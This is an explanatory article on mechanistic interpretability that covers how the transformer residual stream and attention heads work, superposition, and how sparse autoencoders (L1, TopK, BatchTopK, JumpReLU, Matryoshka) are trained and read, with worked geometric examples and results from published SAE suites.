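# Sparse Autoencoders and Attention Methods for Finding and Tracking Features in the Transformer Residual Stream

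## What is the residual stream, and why are its contents hard to read?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Between input and output, the network keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back, so the vector is always the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all the layers so far.

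*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between all the layers. This makes it an obvious place to look for what a model has computed about a text, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs through its internal computations, have put a lot of effort into reading it. Its contents are hard to read because they are a vector of unlabeled numbers, and many concepts seem to share the same numbers. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to separate those concepts.

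### The forward pass as a running sum

Let $h_\ell$ stand for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, with one column for each token position. The starting value $h_0$ is the embedding, a learned vector for each token (in many models plus a second one for its position). A layer then has two parts, an attention layer and a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two updates as

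$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives the whole forward pass as one sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big).$$

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the unembedding is linear, a researcher can apply it to one component's term in the sum and calculate how much that component added to the logit of a particular token.

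These equations leave out layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each layer uses it. For a fixed input, most of this operation is a linear map that researchers can fold into the neighbouring weights, and the rest is a scalar that multiplies every contribution. Most analyses use this approximation.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, whatever it writes stays there until a later layer writes its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. Information can therefore persist for many layers, but whether a concept keeps the same direction across them has to be tested empirically.

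### What an attention head does

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If $h_s$ is the vector at position $s$, a head's output at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, h_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, h_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

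The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned. Each head works in $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, often 64 or 128. The softmax makes the weights $A_{t,s}$ sum to one over positions $s \le t$.

Written like this, the head splits into two parts. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit (for query and key). It scores each pair of positions and so determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit (for output and value), and it determines what the head copies from a position once it attends there. To show how separable the two circuits are, Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which one runs an attention-only model, records every attention pattern, and runs the model again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

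The separation of the QK and OV circuits causes errors, which "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports in small trained models. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has access only to "keep", the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

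Attention is also the only route by which information gets from one position to another. The MLP computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and it does this for each position $t$ separately with the same weights. Layer normalization and the unembedding work on one position at a time as well, and the additions only ever combine vectors at the same position. Take the attention layers away and the model has nothing to go on but the current token and its place in the text. The best it could then do is to learn which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

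### The indirect object task

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". To predict it, a model has to identify the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other. It makes this prediction at the final "to", whose embedding holds no information about Mary or John, so attention has to bring that information from earlier words.

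Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made this the standard test case for GPT-2 small and named it indirect object identification. Across 100,000 sentences of this form, with varied names, places and objects, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) revisits the task and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two papers may define a correct answer differently. It is easier for the right name to outscore the repeated one than to outscore the whole vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues measured an average probability of 49% for the right name.

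They traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads. In rough outline, some heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" or to the token just after it, and write a signal that the name is a repeat. At "to", a second group, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), attend to the second "John" and copy that signal to their own position. The signal then enters the queries of the name mover heads, also at "to", and lowers their attention to both Johns. The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to into the output.

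The S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend by acting on their QK circuits, while the copying is a fixed property of the name movers' OV circuits. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by passing the vectors of many names through those OV circuits and then the unembedding. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

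Much of the evidence for this account comes from ablation, which means removing a component or a direction during a forward pass to measure its effect on the output. The simplest way to ablate a component is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, probably because later parts of the model rely on the component's average output, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name is present but not which name it is. When they ablated all heads outside the circuit this way and left the MLPs alone, 87% of the logit difference remained.

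However, ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over the copying. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was doing nothing.

A second gap in this account matters more for the residual stream. The account lists heads, but it is harder to determine what those heads write. Wang and colleagues inferred that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and a stronger one for its position, but they had to build special sets of altered sentences to tell the two apart. Both signals are in the same vector at "to", along with everything else the model has written there, and nothing in the raw numbers identifies them.

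### Features, directions and coordinates

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for example "this name has occurred before". Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

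The usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. If feature $i$ has unit direction $w_i$ and is active with strength $f_i$, the vector is approximately

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i,$$

and the dot product $w_i \cdot h$ gives a reading of the feature. A well-known early case is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The assumption also makes steering possible, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations during a forward pass so as to push the output towards or away from the concept. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Steering and simple linear classifiers work for many concepts, but researchers have also found features that span several dimensions or lie along curves.

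Many neurons, the individual coordinates inside an MLP, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single concept, seem to be rare in large language models. This makes features harder to read than if each had its own coordinate. Polysemantic neurons are common even though the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons.

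There is no reason for features in the residual stream to line up with individual coordinates. Suppose we replace $h$ with $Rh$ for any rotation $R$, every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$, and every matrix $W$ that writes to it with $RW$. Since $WR^\top R h = Wh$, each layer receives the same inputs and the model computes the same function (setting aside a small dependence on coordinates in layer normalization), even though the coordinates of the stream now hold different values. Interpretability researchers therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

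Trained models don't quite behave as this argument predicts. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced this in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. They ruled out layer normalization as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They also trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models performed just as well, so the outliers' alignment with particular coordinates looks like a side effect of training rather than something the model needs.

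They mainly suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains why that could matter. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and then undo the rotation, plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

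None of this makes the coordinates much more readable. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in the last layer to a crude default of constantly predicting common words. These outliers have a real function, but this is still far from each coordinate representing one concept.

### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

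If features are directions, each can be read without interference from the rest when they are all at right angles to each other, even if they don't follow the coordinates. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ such directions, and a language model would probably benefit from representing far more features than that. The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to it.

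Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are not orthogonal. The price is interference, the false signal that one active feature adds to the reading of another. The smallest case that shows both has three features, A, B and C, in a plane, with unit directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\,0), \qquad b = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad c = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

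The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. We read a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the stored vector, which gives the feature's own strength minus half the sum of the other features' strengths.

| Active, each at strength 1 | Stored vector | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
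| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the reading of A is right and the other two are wrong. If features can't have negative strength, a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) corrects both errors. When A and B are active, each reads 0.5, half its true value, and a ReLU can't correct that. When all three are active, the vectors cancel, and the result is identical to an empty input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder could tell those two cases apart.

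No arrangement of the arrows would remove the problem. For $n$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different directions add up to at least $n(n-m)/m$. For three directions in a plane, this minimum is 1.5, which the triangle reaches with six ordered pairs at 0.25 each.

The same geometry complicates steering. Adding one unit of $a$ to the vector raises the reading of A by 1 and lowers the readings of B and C by 0.5 each. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes this as a practical obstacle in language models, where changing one feature in the residual stream also alters the influence of the features that overlap with it.

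### Why sparsity makes the interference tolerable

The triangle works badly when several features are active at once, so its usefulness depends on how often that happens. Suppose each of the three features is active independently on half of all inputs. Two or more are then active half the time, and the scheme is nearly useless. If each is active on 1% of inputs, exactly one is active about 2.9% of the time and two or more about 0.03% of the time. Roughly one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature then gives a wrong reading, and the model can represent a third feature that it would otherwise have had to drop.

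This account comes from the 2022 toy-model paper. Others had speculated about superposition before, but Elhage and colleagues showed it emerging in trained networks and worked out when it pays. They generated inputs $x$ in which each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze $x$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

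The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so we can see from them what the network learned. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the features it stored depended on sparsity. When features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

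*Toy Models of Superposition* explains this by splitting the expected error by the number of features active at once. As $S$ approaches 1, the cases with one active feature or none dominate, and with one active feature the ReLU removes negative interference. This is why three equally important and equally sparse features form an equilateral triangle. Positive interference is harder to remove. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's reading. The network learns a slightly negative bias $b$ to suppress this, and lengthens its weight vectors to compensate for what the bias subtracts from true signals.

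How well a feature can be read depends heavily on whether the readout is nonlinear. Shi and colleagues analyze two on-or-off features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout approaches all of it as they become rarer. A linear classifier can therefore score poorly even when the information is present. An MLP layer can apply a threshold as the ReLU readout does, but the OV circuit of an attention head is a linear map, so it carries interference along with the signal.

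It is less certain how much of this holds in real language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalize beyond their small networks, and Barez and colleagues still listed superposition as a hypothesis in 2026. Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence, because they can arise without superposition. For example, two features at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the neurons, make both neurons polysemantic even though the features don't overlap. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident of initialization in networks that have enough neurons for every feature. The case for superposition in the residual stream rests more on the shortage of dimensions and on the many interpretable directions that dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders have recovered.

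The triangle was also easy to read because its three directions were given in advance. In a trained transformer, nobody knows the directions or how many there are. Researchers can record only the summed vector at each token, and they have to infer the directions from those vectors.

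## How does a sparse autoencoder split a residual-stream vector into features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on activation vectors recorded from a language model. It approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Training adjusts the directions until these sums reproduce the recorded vectors well. Researchers hope the resulting directions match the model's own features.

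### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns a residual-stream vector $h$ into a list of strengths $f_i$, one for each latent (a latent is one unit of the dictionary). The decoder turns the strengths back into a vector:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $f_i d_i$ is what that latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ accounts for what all activations have in common. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in $h$, but on any token almost all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. The average number of nonzero strengths per token is called L0.

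In the original design, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(h) = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. Without a penalty, an SAE with enough latents could copy $h$ perfectly using more or less arbitrary directions. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient to train on.

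Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the SAE could halve the penalty and keep the same reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling every decoder direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this factor, while other groups rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step.

One common measure of the error, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the mean squared error by the error from always predicting the average activation. Another common measure replaces $h$ with $\hat h$ in the middle of a forward pass and records how much worse the language model predicts text. A reconstruction can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second, because a small error may lie in a direction that later layers depend on.

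### The three-direction example with an encoder

The directions $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the three earlier features A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Suppose an SAE has found these directions exactly. Its encoder takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction and sets negative results to zero. Its decoder uses the same three directions, and all the biases are zero.

| Active, each at strength 1 | Stored vector | Encoder's strengths (A, B, C) | Reconstruction | Sparsest exact strengths |
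|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | (1, 1, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only A is active, the SAE reconstructs the vector exactly. When A and B are both active, interference makes the encoder return each at half strength. The reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length, so the error accounts for a quarter of the vector's squared length. The dictionary is correct here, so the error comes entirely from the encoder.

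Better encoder weights can't fix this. Let latent A have encoder weights $w$ and bias $\beta$. To return 1 whenever A is active alone, with B or with C, it needs

$$w\cdot a + \beta = 1, \qquad w\cdot(a+b) + \beta = 1, \qquad w\cdot(a+c) + \beta = 1.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the others gives $w\cdot b = w\cdot c = 0$. Since $b$ and $c$ span the plane, $w$ must be zero and $\beta$ must be 1. The latent would then return 1 on every input, even an empty one.

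Yet the stored vector does contain the answer. Finding it means solving the sparse recovery problem: given $h$ and the directions, find the fewest nonzero strengths that rebuild $h$. With no negative strengths allowed, the exact solutions for $h = (0.5, 0.87)$ are $(1+t,\ 1+t,\ t)$ for any $t \ge 0$, because $a + b + c = 0$. Only $t = 0$ gets by with two latents, and it gives the true strengths. (If negative strengths were allowed, $-1$ times $c$ would rebuild the vector with a single latent, and the answer would be wrong.)

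A procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit finds this solution in two rounds. Each round picks the direction with the largest dot product with the still unexplained part of the vector, then refits the strengths of all directions picked so far. Here $a$ and $b$ tie in the first round at 0.5. If the procedure picks $a$, the unexplained part is $(0, 0.87)$, which has a dot product of 0.75 with $b$ and −0.75 with $c$. It picks $b$ next, and refitting gives both $a$ and $b$ a strength of 1.

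In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of this result. If two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions, an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity can't recover every sparse set of feature activations, even where an exact solver could. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's outputs span no more dimensions than $h$ itself, which is too few to recover every combination of active features. They call this shortfall the amortization gap because the SAE uses one learned function for all inputs instead of running a new search for each. On GPT-2 activations, they found that encoders with extra layers could give more interpretable latents.

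A stronger solver may not be better for interpretability. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several classic iterative methods before choosing an SAE. They chose it because it scales easily to billions of activations, and because they worried that the iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself can't read. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, like an MLP layer, so the two are about equally powerful. This argument seems strongest for the one-layer model in their paper, because a deeper model could in principle untangle a vector over several layers.

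Some evidence also suggests that a weak encoder affects the dictionary as well as the strengths. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses synthetic data with known features to compare SAEs with a solver that works on each input separately. Given enough dimensions, the solver recovered the features almost perfectly, while the SAEs' latents had an average correlation of only 0.2 to 0.5 with them. Running the solver on an SAE's learned dictionary did not close the gap, which suggests that the SAE had learned worse directions.

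### Training an SAE on a language model

To collect training data, researchers run the language model over a large body of text and save the residual-stream vector at every token, usually after one chosen layer. They then shuffle the vectors so that each training batch mixes tokens from many texts. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) used a billion tokens for each SAE. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used 40 billion for its largest SAE, which was trained on GPT-4 activations.

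The next step is to normalize the vectors, because their typical lengths can differ between layers by orders of magnitude, and the same $\lambda$ would otherwise have a different effect at each layer. A common choice is to divide all vectors from a layer by one number, so that their average squared length takes a fixed value. Gao and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, which gives each token equal weight. This matters most for the first token of a text, whose activation is often far larger than those of other tokens. Some groups discard such vectors.

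Dictionary size depends mostly on the available compute, because training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to contain a latent for it. Open SAEs for mid-sized models often have 16 to 64 latents per residual-stream dimension.

Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead latents, which stop activating during training. A latent that never activates receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it cannot recover. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no steps to prevent it. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically resets the encoder weights of dead latents to match activations that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

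Gao and colleagues combined two other remedies. They started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that it initially reads and writes the same direction. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents, meaning those inactive for about 10 million tokens, to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This loss uses the 512 or so dead latents with the highest encoder outputs, has a weight of 1/32, and adds about 10% to the computation. With both remedies, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead at the end of training.

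### What each sparsity rule fixes and costs

The L1 penalty is easy to train with, but it makes active latents too weak, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose only A is active, at strength 1, and its decoder direction has length 1. The SAE then minimizes $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best strength is 0.9, even though 1 would rebuild the vector perfectly. With A and B both active, the best strengths are $1 - \lambda$ each, or 0.8. Shrinkage comes from the loss, unlike the halving in the example above, so an exact solver minimizing this loss would produce it too.

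Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for shrinkage. For each token, they kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the activation strengths that minimized the reconstruction error. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, this tended to raise the strengths, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between these SAEs and those using the rule Gao and colleagues proposed, so the L1 SAEs probably also activated worse latents.

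TopK keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, without the L1 penalty that causes shrinkage, and the researcher chooses L0 directly instead of searching for the right $\lambda$. On GPT-2 small, TopK gave a lower error than L1 at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. One drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much its vector contains. TopK SAEs also overfit to $k$, so the error gets noticeably worse if many more latents are allowed to be active after training than during it.

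BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch instead of to each token. It keeps the $nk$ largest encoder outputs across a batch of $n$ tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found that some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the low counts came from the marker that opens each text, whose vector carries little information. BatchTopK had lower error than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. However, whether a latent is active for a token during training depends on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this dependence when the autoencoder is used, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule after training with a single fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest outputs that the rule kept.

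JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets outputs below it to zero, and leaves outputs above it unchanged. In the earlier example of five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, a plain ReLU needs a bias of about −0.31 to zero the outputs of an active feature's neighbours, and that bias also cuts the active feature's own output from 1 to 0.69. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.4 zeroes the neighbours and leaves the active feature's output at 1.

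The thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly almost never changes the loss on a single token, so the gradient is zero. Across many tokens, though, some outputs lie near the threshold, so the expected loss changes smoothly as the threshold moves. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimate the gradient of the expected loss from the outputs in a narrow window around each threshold. This lets them penalize the number of active latents directly, instead of using L1 as a stand-in. On Gemma 2 9B, their reconstructions were at least as good as those from TopK.

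JumpReLU and TopK both produce a few latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret, although these made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,000 latents. JumpReLU's penalty also doesn't let the researcher set L0 in advance. Bussmann and colleagues measured a lower error for BatchTopK than for JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions at every L0 they tried except the lowest.

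None of these rules undoes the halving in the three-direction example, because they change which latents are active but leave the strength of each active latent as a single linear function of $h$.

Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, addresses a different problem, which gets worse as dictionaries grow. A comma is also a punctuation mark, so representing it with two latents, one general and one specific, costs two active latents. It is cheaper to have one comma latent whose direction includes the "punctuation" part. A large SAE may then lose its general punctuation latent, or keep one that fails to activate on commas (this second outcome is called absorption). Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order, choose several cut-off points $m$, and require the first $m$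 latents to rebuild the vector without the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}(h) = \sum_{m} \Big\| h - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(h)\, d_i \Big\|^2.$$

Matryoshka SAE training also includes the auxiliary loss for dead latents. The early latents must reconstruct commas without a comma-specific latent, so keeping a general latent that covers them helps. On synthetic data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE's general latent was inactive whenever a more specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's general latent stayed active. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs were better at detecting and erasing chosen concepts, but their reconstructions were slightly worse and training took somewhat longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that they also don't guarantee that two training runs find the same latents.

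### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Two papers from 2023 established the method for language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. To score a latent's interpretability, they had a language model describe the latent from example texts and then use the description to predict its strength on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. On average, SAE latents scored well above individual coordinates, random directions and principal components, but the advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the final layer.

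Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer instead of a residual stream. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and analyzed one with 4,096 latents in detail. They found that more training data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. It was not yet known whether the method would work on a large model.

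In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Dead latents were a serious problem in the larger dictionaries, making up 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, compared with 2% of the smallest. A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. A smaller share of its latents were dead, so it had more live latents (roughly 15 million) than Anthropic's largest dictionary (roughly 12 million), which was about twice its size.

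Both groups found that the training loss falls predictably as SAEs get larger. Gao and colleagues fitted the normalized error on GPT-4 as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active, $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-0.017 - 0.042 \ln k} + e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}.$$

Only the first term depends on $n$. With 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary reduces that term by about 11%, and the second term is about 0.20. The fit predicts a total of about 0.30 for 16 million latents, and it implies that about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. Extrapolating that far is risky, but a formula without the second term fitted the data substantially worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that SAEs can't capture.

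The measured quality of the GPT-4 SAE depends heavily on the metric. Gao and colleagues inserted its reconstructions into GPT-4 and compared the increase in loss with the increase from setting the residual stream to zero. By this measure, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. But zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to estimate how much pretraining compute a language model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the reconstructions inserted, which was 10% of GPT-4's compute.

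Low error isn't a goal in itself either. They note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each possible vector its own latent, but it would explain nothing.

### Open suites and the designs of 2026

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive, so most researchers outside the large companies use published ones. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, and for some layers of the 27B model.

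*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at each layer, and with up to a million at four chosen depths. The SAEs combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training and use two penalties to fix weaknesses of JumpReLU. The first is a quadratic penalty that pulls L0 towards a target set by the researcher, between 10 and 150 in the released SAEs. The second penalizes very frequent latents and can eliminate those that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Every SAE also has a version fine-tuned on the chat-trained model's own responses.

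The other large suite, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), has SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, with up to 35 billion parameters. The SAEs use plain TopK with 50 or 100 active latents. For the mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the network's weights, the suite includes dictionaries with 64 times as many latents as dimensions.

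Changes to the basic design in 2026 have been fairly modest. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) limits each decoder direction to a few randomly chosen coordinates. With 7 coordinates out of 2,048, an SAE for Qwen2.5-3B needs 293 times fewer decoder values and keeps 84% of the ordinary SAE's score for recovered loss. That score uses a zeroed residual stream as its baseline, which is lenient, so it probably understates the drop in quality. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a learned timescale for each latent to BatchTopK, since some properties of a text last longer than others.

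Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, ask whether an SAE should rebuild the whole vector. They measure how much small changes in each direction of $h$ affect the final layer on average, and keep only the most influential 1,536 of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. They also propose an SAE that applies a learned linear map first and then uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. Most of the improvement came from this design, which beat existing SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but gave only marginal gains on another benchmark. Discarding the less influential dimensions helped slightly, and only when very few latents were allowed.

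Other groups have tried to close the amortization gap by building a better solver into the SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time. According to Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues, this improves reconstruction on language models but has neither made latents better at detecting concepts nor reduced absorption, and it needs one encoder pass for every active latent. Closing the gap may therefore not improve interpretability much. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the team has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs, even as it releases more of them.

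### Reading a latent

A trained latent is a number and a direction, so researchers still have to work out what it represents. They usually start with the texts that activate it most strongly. For one latent in the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, these are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations include references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of this latent's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all fitted the description well. They had picked this latent because it was easy to interpret, so it isn't typical.

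Top examples can also mislead. Gao and colleagues mention a feature from earlier work that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" gets a high automatic score because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but it also covers many in which the feature is inactive. They judged that many activations of their own latents, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough. The first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries give a sense of typical scores. Among them, a latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one for parts of names scored 0.33. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description didn't help predict when it was active.

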